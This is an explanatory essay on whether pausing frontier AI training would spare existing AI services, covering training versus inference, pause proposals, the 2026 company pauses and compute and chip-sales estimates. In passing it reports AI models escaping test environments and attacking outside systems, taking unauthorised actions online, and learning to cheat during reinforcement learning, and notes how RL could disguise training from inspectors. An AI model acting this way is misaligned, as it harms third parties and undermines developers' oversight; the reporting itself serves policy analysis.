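# Would Pausing AI Training Spare the Services People Already Depend On?

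## What a training-only pause is and why it looks cheap

A training-only pause is a halt to the training of stronger frontier AI models that leaves existing models available. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Campaigners and researchers have proposed such pauses since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. The proposals differ on how long the pause should last and who should enforce it, but their supporters tend to reassure people that the chatbots and coding tools already in use would carry on as before.

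That reassurance rests on a technical fact, which is that making a model and using it are separate activities.

### How companies make and run a model

A model's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Training is the computation that sets their values.

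The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Engineers feed the model a huge amount of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment. A program compares those probabilities with the fragment that actually came next, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text fluently and has picked up a great deal of factual knowledge, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

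In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and an automatic test or another model scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of a model's skill at long, practical tasks comes from this stage.

Before release, the company tests the finished model and adds safeguards. It then copies the weights onto servers and opens them to customers. Running the model to produce output is called inference. When a customer sends a question, the servers use the weights to generate an answer piece by piece, without changing the weights. Inference needs chips, electricity and staff but no further training, so a company could stop training its next model immediately and keep serving the present one.

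Inside a data centre, training is harder to distinguish from serving customers. RL involves a lot of inference, because a model has to produce attempts before they can be scored, so an inspector who finds chips running a model cannot assume that they are serving a customer. Scher and colleagues base their monitoring scheme on this distinction, and it would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

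### The argument for a cheap pause

The claim that a training-only pause would cost little runs as follows:

1. Businesses, governments and armed forces depend on AI services that are already running.
2. A pause on training leaves those services running.
3. A training-only pause therefore avoids most of the economic and military disruption that stopping AI would cause.

The argument for a training-only pause gets stronger as people rely more on AI. An office that hands its paperwork to a model will in time lose the staff who knew how to do it and let its older software lapse. An army that plans around AI analysis becomes dependent in the same way, and losing that analysis could also give an enemy an advantage. Each such change makes a full shutdown harder, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may then find a shutdown too disruptive to carry out. A pause on training alone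 seems like it would still be feasible, because existing models would keep running.

A small version of the alternative happened in the summer of 2026, when export controls took two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, entirely out of service for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Customers who had built on either model had to wait or switch to another, but in a general shutdown they would have nothing comparable to switch to.

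Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, centred their proposed agreement on training partly to limit its cost. They considered the objection that leaving chips in place is too risky. If countries scrapped their AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else time to intervene. The researchers still chose a more permissive scheme that preserves "the safe use of existing AI models". They acknowledge that it gives up beneficial capabilities, surrenders the American lead in AI and imposes costs on industry and financial markets.

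Scher and colleagues also attach a condition that affects premise 2: the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. If a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. Governments can therefore leave existing services alone only if the models behind them are not yet that dangerous or capable. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that their scheme would suffice if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it might not if they delayed. By June 2026, Anthropic was disclosing that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That falls well short of a model doing AI research by itself, but it is a step towards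 the point where a training-only rule would no longer be enough.

### From the 2023 letter to PauseAI

The best-known early version is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 31,000 signatures. The institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but no moratorium followed.

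The letter already made the argument from continuity. It promised an "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it had and adapt to them, and it called for researchers to spend the pause making those systems more accurate and trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, said that the pause did not cover systems already on the market and would bind very few companies. It proposed to draw the line by the total computation in a training run, as a rough measure of how powerful the resulting model would be.

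Two features made the 2023 proposal look less disruptive. The pause would last only six months, and the institute argued that nobody could catch up in that time. The proposal must also have been meant to allow some maintenance training (small weight changes that keep a model safe, current or suited to a customer), because making existing systems more accurate would in practice mean changing their weights. A debate later that year among people worried about AI risk produced a similar view. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant or whether one was possible, but broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban new frontier models and spare smaller ones, perhaps under a licensing agency.

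PauseAI, a volunteer movement that organises protests and lobbies politicians, asks for something longer and wider. In its standing proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty among all members of the United Nations, with an international agency on the model of the one for atomic energy. Countries could begin alone, the United States above all, but PauseAI does not expect them to hold back for long while competitors carry on. Training of general systems beyond GPT-4 would stop until their safety could be guaranteed, and PauseAI allows that this may never happen. A system counts as beyond GPT-4 if it meets any one of three tests:

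- it has more than 10^12 parameters (roughly, weights);
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, the unit for single arithmetic operations;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. But under PauseAI's proposal, the new agency would approve deployments as well as training runs, and only models without dangerous capabilities could be deployed. The agency could leave every present service running, or it could withdraw some of the most heavily used. Withdrawals have become a more realistic possibility since PauseAI wrote the proposal. Nolan describes American officials restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 because its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic's models. PauseAI's plan therefore includes a training pause but does not guarantee premise 2.

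Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit: they would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Several models in use when they wrote had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, including, by their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24). People could keep using these models, but nobody could lawfully train new ones with that much compute. The proposal also restricts research into better algorithms, because a ban on large runs alone would still let AI become more capable through methods that need less compute.

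Legislators have proposed a looser version of the idea. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. "Development" can include much more than training, which matters when estimating the bill's effects. The bill had poor prospects in the Republican-controlled Congress.

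### Pacing is a different proposal

Much of the public discussion in 2026 has been about "pacing", which people easily confuse with a pause. The word spread with "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing later, with a third party to hold every company to the same rules.

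In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. But pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators check. He set out three steps:

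1. Companies give embedded evaluators access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He believes that an extra year or two now would be very valuable, and that developers could have it "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

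So Amodei's essays don't support a training-only pause or provide evidence that one would be cheap. Under his plan, customers would keep getting better models, only later. Even this milder idea has no agreed definition. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, likes the principle of choosing a speed and thinks a pause would probably be a blunder, but complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating with China. Such a pause would stop experiments as well as training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training of their own in 2026, but neither adopted anything like a lasting halt.

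### Two losses, and the one the argument leaves out

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion follows only if most of the disruption would come from services stopping, and little from services failing to improve. The conclusion's supporters seldom state this assumption.

Losing a model is different from losing improvements to it. If a bank's model is shut off, the bank loses the difference between what the model did and what its staff and older software can do without it. If the model keeps running but never improves, the loss is the difference between that model and the one the bank would have had next year. Nolan's report includes an example of each. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5, which they had been using, while OpenAI's customers had to wait for the full release of GPT-5.6, an improvement they had been expecting.

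A little algebra shows how the two add up. Let *S* be what a running service is worth per month over and above doing without it, and let *g* be the amount by which continued training would raise that worth each month. A full shutdown of both training and services lasting *T* months then costs

*S* × *T* + ½ × *g* × *T*²

A training-only pause removes the first term, the lost service, but leaves the second, the lost improvement, unchanged.

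If *S* is 100 and *g* is 5 (both invented figures), a six-month shutdown loses 600 in service and 90 in improvement, so a training-only pause avoids 87% of the total loss. Over two years the losses are 2,400 and 1,440, and the share avoided drops to about 63%. The two losses are equal at 40 months. This calculation leaves out losses after the pause ends. If progress resumes from where it stopped and at its old speed, users stay *T* months behind where they would have been. The calculation also assumes steady gains, but Amodei says that progress has been accelerating, which would make the two losses equal sooner.

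The reassurance was therefore more plausible for the six months proposed in 2023 than for PauseAI's open-ended halt or the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. The argument could still hold for a longer pause, but judging it requires estimating *g*, and the fact that today's services would keep running doesn't help with that.

For some groups, the lost improvement is nearly all that matters. Investors pay today for profits expected years ahead, so they can lose money on the day a pause becomes credible, while every service is still running normally. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, and that a record one-third of the country's wealth depended on those stocks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint, the company was preparing to sell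 shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf meant this as a criticism of Amodei's motives, but it also suggests that buyers of the shares would be paying mostly for business Anthropic does not yet have.

Military commanders face a different problem, because the value of their systems depends on what the other side has. A model that finds targets or defends a network as well as it did last year is worth less if an adversary's model has improved since. A training-only pause would spare an army the immediate shock of losing its tools, but whether it would spare anything more depends on who else stops training.

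## Decide which work stops, for whom and for how long

AI companies train models for several purposes, and some of that training keeps existing services working well. A pause could forbid nearly all training or very little. Nobody can estimate what users would lose until someone decides which work stops, who has to stop and for how long.

### What each kind of work does for a running service

Pretraining produces a new base model, which reaches customers months later if at all, so it adds nothing to a service that is already running. RL affects customers more directly, because a company can train the model it already sells with more RL and release the result as a better version.

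Small experiments are training runs, often on models well below frontier size, that researchers use to test a method before spending heavily on it. Customers never use these models, but they benefit later because the experiments help determine how good the next large run will be. Some safety research is also done this way.

Customer fine-tuning matters more directly, because the retrained model is itself the service. A law firm, for example, might have an existing model trained a little further on its own documents. If fine-tuning stopped, the firm would keep its present version but could not update it when the law changed. Fine-tuning can take very little computing. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes adapting models of two sizes to Cantonese. All the training before reinforcement learning took 327 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), and the main reinforcement learning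 stage took 1,697. Even if every chip had been an Nvidia H100 running at full speed, the total would be about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the 10^22 at which Scher and colleagues would start to require approval.

Companies fix safety problems mainly by retraining the model to refuse harmful requests, or by leaving the model unchanged and adding a classifier, a separate program that spots and blocks such requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using both. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, its new model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. But Astra and Sol are different models, so we can't tell from these results how much a small update to Sol would have narrowed the gap.

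Engineers also train small models to imitate a large model's answers, because they are cheaper to run. Without new small models, the service would continue, but the company would have fewer ways to cut costs or serve more people with the same chips.

Internal inference does not change a model's weights. Staff use it to write code, test safeguards, monitor other models and produce material for the next training run. Some of this work keeps the service customers use running and some helps build the next model, often on the same machines.

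### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

A rollout is an attempt that a model makes during reinforcement learning. Each update changes the model slightly, so it has to produce fresh rollouts for the next round. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour and Assuncao, 2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where the data stay fixed, and notes that rollouts come from the same inference software that companies use to serve customers.

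Generating rollouts can take up most of the work. *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of computing resources when a rollout may run to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), and predicts a larger share as tasks get longer. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger during a short first stage of RL. Those shares rose to 81% and 87% in the next stage, when the models wrote much longer reasoning.

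An inspector who counts chip-hours could describe an RL run very differently from one who counts arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per weight to generate a token, and training on that token takes about six. If the software trains on each attempt once, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations, even where it takes four-fifths of the time, because chips generating text spend much of that time waiting for data from memory.

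The two parts of RL don't have to happen in the same place either. *ReFlow* (2026) describes systems in which one set of machines generates attempts while another updates the weights, so an inspector who visited just the first set would see only inference.

Even the rollouts left over from RL may need controls. Developers usually throw them away after use, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports that they contain what the model learned. If so, a company that had kept the rollouts from an earlier RL run, or obtained a rival's, might transfer much of the benefit to another model through what looked like ordinary fine-tuning.

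### Three scopes

A *narrow* pause stops only very large final training runs, the ones that produce a new frontier model. A *middle* pause stops all training meant to raise capability, whatever its size. A *broad* pause stops every change to weights. All three leave existing models running.

| Kind of work | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Largest runs stop | Stops | Stops |
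| RL | Largest runs stop | Stops, except for maintenance | Stops |
| Small experiments | Continue | Stop if they aim at capability | Stop |
| Customer fine-tuning | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Safety fixes by retraining | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Smaller copies | Continue | Continue if no stronger than the original | Stop |
| Internal inference | Continues, except inside a stopped run | Continues, except inside a stopped run | Continues, except inside a stopped run |

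The scopes differ most in their effect on maintenance training. Suppose someone finds a new way to word requests that gets a deployed model to write working attack software. Under a narrow pause, the company retrains the model to refuse and releases the update as it would today.

Under a middle pause it may do the same, but somebody has to check that the update is only a repair. That could be hard, because engineers use the same RL methods to teach a model to refuse an attack and to program better. The obvious check is to test the model's general ability before and after each update.

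Under a broad pause, the company can't retrain the model. It can adjust filters it already has, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or withdraw the model. It might not even be able to build a new classifier, since many classifiers are themselves trained models. Heavier filtering also affects honest customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity, and that flagged tasks would stop entirely for customers who connect their own software to the model. A broad pause that lasted long enough could push companies into withdrawing services, so it is hard to reconcile with a promise that everything already running will continue.

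A middle pause would also hold back some safety improvements. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to changes in pretraining and more careful grading during reinforcement learning, both of which are hard to separate from building a stronger model. In a test modelled on a real incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran that test without its usual safeguards, so customers would see a much lower rate. Still, if training had stopped before Astra, they would have stayed on Sol.

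### The partial pauses of 2026

Two companies each stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026 after their own models broke into other people's computers.

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company added that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, which was then unreleased. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

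- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives both developments as reasons for slowing down. By then the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Right after the Hugging Face attack, it had also paused research inference with frontier models wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI restarted the large RL run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for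 two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products, smaller-scale training and other research continued in the meantime.

OpenAI did not publish a total cost, though it spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The most precise figure it gave was for its new monitoring, which needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. That expense continues after the pause ends. Outside experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither figure measures what OpenAI lost by not training during the pause.

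Anthropic's pause had a similar origin. On July 30 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without their cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems because an outside tester had left internet access open. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, disclosed that the company had paused higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks on unreleased models. The company also paused outside cyber tests of those models and, briefly, its own.

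During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor these environments. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, while some high-risk environments still awaited manual review or a newer classifier. The company didn't say how much the pause cost. It says that in early April, months before the incidents, it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and halting most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported those moves alongside the training pause, but they didn't result from it. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its RL environments for about a month that spring, and in February it had discarded three days of RL on one model that was learning to cheat.

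Customers seem to have noticed little. Neither company reported an interruption to existing services. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) still contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's view that its guardrails made one unnecessary. The public learned of Anthropic's own pause only when the company announced it. OpenAI's customers had to wait longer for Astra. For Anthropic's customers, the most visible effect of the year's safety work was probably the halt to new features in the spring, which had nothing to do with stopping training.

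In November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), no incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as intended. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026).

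### Why a few weeks cannot stand in for years

These episodes show that a company can briefly stop part of its training without disturbing its customers. They are much weaker evidence about a long pause, partly because companies spend months preparing models for release. OpenAI was preparing Astra for release during the same weeks that it held back RL for later versions. A short gap in training may never cause a gap in releases, but a two-year gap certainly would once the company had released whatever it had already trained.

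If progress is steady, the improvement users lose grows with the square of the pause's length. A two-year pause is 52 times as long as a two-week one, but users would lose about 2,700 times as much improvement.

Each company also chose what to stop and when to restart, and kept most of its research going, which a lasting rule would not allow. Customers who wanted something better could switch to a competitor that was still training. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but said the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

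### How a rule could fix the scope

Lawmakers need something they can measure. The oldest suggestion is a compute threshold, such as PauseAI's 10^25 FLOP or Scher and colleagues' 10^24 FLOP. A threshold suits a narrow pause because very large runs are easy to define and hard to hide. A threshold alone can't define a middle pause, because it doesn't distinguish training runs by their purpose.

Compute thresholds are also hard to apply to models that have already passed them. Suppose a deployed model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and needs a safety update that takes 10^21 FLOP. If the rule counts all the training the model has ever had, the update is illegal, and a pause meant to be narrow becomes broad for the models people use most. If the rule counts each new run separately, the company can keep improving the model through many small runs. The rule could instead count the total new training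 a model receives after the pause begins, with a separate allowance for maintenance.

A rule can instead take effect when a model fails a safety test. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out such a scheme. Developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developer has understood the problem and put adequate precautions in place. The paper considers four versions, from a purely voluntary one to a legal duty, and leaves open where to set the danger threshold.

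Alaga and Schuett's scheme would affect existing services, because developers would also stop deploying the failed model and restrict access to similar models already in use. The scheme would halt fine-tuning and RL on the failed model, yet Alaga and Schuett list both among the ways to make it safer during the pause. Any version used in practice would need an exception for repairs.

OpenAI's handling of Astra was a milder, voluntary use of the same idea. A test result triggered restrictions, and work restarted as it met the new security requirements. But a company can drop a voluntary trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause under certain conditions, arguing that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals continued, according to TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Amodei now wants a legal trigger. *Anthropic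 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that his November proposals would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

The same proposals include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treated the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

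A waiting period is almost the reverse of a training-only pause. It restricts one kind of internal inference but lets training continue with help from older models. The quoted wording would not stop a company from selling the new model in the meantime, so customers would lose only any speedup the newest model would have given research during those weeks. Of the three rules, this one would affect them least, and it is also the furthest from an actual halt.

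### Three test proposals

The cost of a pause depends on its length and reach as much as on its scope, so it helps to work with fixed cases. Three will do:

- *The six-month pause* applies worldwide and ends on a date everyone knows in advance. It resembles what the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.
- *The US-only pause* lasts two years. It binds American companies wherever their data centres are, and anyone else who trains models in the United States. Companies elsewhere may keep training. PauseAI's idea of the United States going first could begin like this, and so could a domestic law on the lines of the Sanders bill.
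- *The open-ended pause* applies worldwide and lasts until an international body accepts that stronger models would be safe. Nobody can say when that will be, or whether it will happen at all. PauseAI's treaty and the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted are both of this type.

All three cases use the middle scope. A narrow pause might not stop progress for long, because companies could keep improving their models through smaller runs, and a broad one would put existing services at risk by forbidding repairs. In each case, companies may sell, run and do maintenance training on the models they had finished when the pause began. Each case also assumes that everyone bound by the rule obeys it. That assumption is generous for the open-ended pause, because a company or government would have years in which to cheat and could readily use RL to hide it.

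## Measure how much computing would stop

Stopping training reduces the work chips do, even if every customer service stays up. The number of chips affected depends on how AI companies divide their compute between research and customers. They seldom publish this, so outsiders have to work it out from electricity figures, leaked accounts and share prospectuses.

### How outsiders estimate the split

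The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. Its analysts first estimate how much compute a company has, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, and then how the company divides it.

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Analysts know roughly how much power each type of chip draws, so they can estimate the number of chips from the total power by making some assumptions about the mix of types. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

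OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on the estimated size of its fleet. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 900,000 H100s around the clock for the year, a plausible average given that the fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over that time.

Power figures don't show what the chips were doing, so the split between research and customers is estimated from spending. Accountants record computing for research as one expense and computing for paying customers as another. Epoch AI concludes from reported figures of this kind that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and about half to inference for users. In 2024, the larger share went to research.

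Other evidence suggests a research share above half. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the writer Zitron reported on audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and booked $10.59 billion of it (62%) as research and development and $6.05 billion (35%) as the cost of earning revenue, that is, serving customers. Microsoft was not OpenAI's only supplier, so this isn't a better estimate for the whole company, but it shows that the estimate can easily shift by ten points. In separate work on OpenAI's profitability, Epoch AI itself used 40% for inference.

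A pause would probably stop a smaller share of computing than any of these research figures. Research compute includes internal inference, which a pause would mostly allow. OpenAI's total also leaves out the servers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), counting those servers might add 25% to OpenAI's compute, or 50% at most. All of the added compute is inference, so a research share of 50% would fall to 40%, or to 33% if the servers added 50%.

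These figures all describe 2025, and the industry has changed considerably since. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third-quarter figure at nearly $10 billion. But this spending covers more than serving customers, as Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, points out, so the totals don't show how much went to each use.

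The research share may well have fallen this year. It fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025, and customers have since taken up AI agents very quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute this year, to about $50 billion, and could have put much of the increase into research.

### Most research is not the final run

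A narrow pause stops only the largest final training runs, which account for a small part of spending on research computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which had to publish their research costs to list their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
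|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released.

Denain and Wu took the Chinese companies' total for research from the prospectuses, but they had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They divided the number of operations behind each released model by the chips' estimated actual speed, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours if the chips achieve a quarter of that peak. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allowed mainly for speeds between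 15% and 35% of the peak and prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one product, the video generator Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they couldn't remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total.

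These percentages measure spending. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, because experiments lose time to failed jobs and waits between runs. Final runs therefore make up a larger share of the calculations performed than of spending. Spending is the better guide to how many chips a pause would free, because a company has to rent a chip whether or not its researchers keep it busy.

### What would stop at the leading developers

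Suppose a company uses half of its compute for research, and a tenth of that half for final training runs. A narrow pause would then free about 5% of the company's compute, and a middle pause would free up to 50%.

The calculation mixes years, taking the half from OpenAI's 2025 figures and the tenth from its 2024 figures. A narrow pause would stop a small share of computing whichever figures are used. The share is 4% if research takes 40% of computing and final runs take OpenAI's 9.6% of research, and 14% if research takes 62% and final runs take MiniMax's 22.6%. A rule based on size would also cover some large runs whose models never go on sale, which Denain and Wu count as other research, and would miss small final runs.

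A middle pause would stop at most 50% of computing, because some research could continue. No developer has published how much compute that research uses.

The freed chips need not sit idle either. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI used smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards during its August pause. Under a narrow pause, companies could use the freed 5% for experiments almost at once. A middle pause would forbid most of those experiments, so companies would have to use the chips to serve customers or leave them idle.

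The five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were working and the five had about half. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half, and that the rest was likely used by smaller developers, open-weight models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

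If all five divide their compute as OpenAI did, a middle pause would free about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the world's working AI compute on the three-month assumption. A narrow pause would free about 2%. At these companies, a US-only pause would free nearly as much as a worldwide one, because all five belong to American groups. A worldwide pause would also stop smaller developers from training, so it would free more than 19%, but nobody has a good estimate of how much more.

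### Why chip makers would lose more than that

Chip makers earn money only when customers expand their fleets or replace worn-out chips, and at present nearly all of it comes from expansion. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's computing stock even if chips never wore out. A pause reduces the need for new chips and frees existing ones for the remaining work.

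Without a pause, for example, a fleet of 100 units of compute would grow to 260 in a year at the 2.6-fold rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave for the world's computing capacity in November 2026. Chip makers would sell the 160 new units.

Now suppose training used half of the fleet's 100 units and a pause frees them. Customers were using the other 50 and will need 130 if their use also grows 2.6-fold. The fleet already has 100, so chip makers sell only 30. If training used a fifth of the fleet instead, customers' needs grow from 80 units to 208, and chip makers sell 108.

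| | New units, year 1 | New units, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 160 | 416 |
| Pause frees a fifth of the fleet | 108 | 333 |
| Pause frees half of the fleet | 30 | 208 |

Freeing half of the fleet therefore cuts the first year's sales by 81%. In the second year, no training chips are left to release, and sales are 50% below what they would have been. Freeing a fifth of the fleet cuts sales by about 33% in the first year and 20% in the second.

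In general, if the fleet grows by a factor *k* each year and a pause frees a share *s* of it, the first year's sales fall by

*s* × *k* / (*k* − 1)

If the fleet would have grown 2.6-fold in a year, chip sales that year fall by about 1.6 times the share of compute that stops. The fall is larger when growth is slower. If the fleet would only have doubled, sales fall by twice the share, so freeing half of the fleet leaves chip makers with no sales for a year. Growth has slowed before. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

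Chip makers could miss their forecasts without having to shrink. A fleet that grew 2.6-fold over the previous year to reach 100 units added about 62 units in that year. Selling 108 units would therefore still be a record, but selling 30 would mean closing half of the production lines and then needing several times as many a year later.

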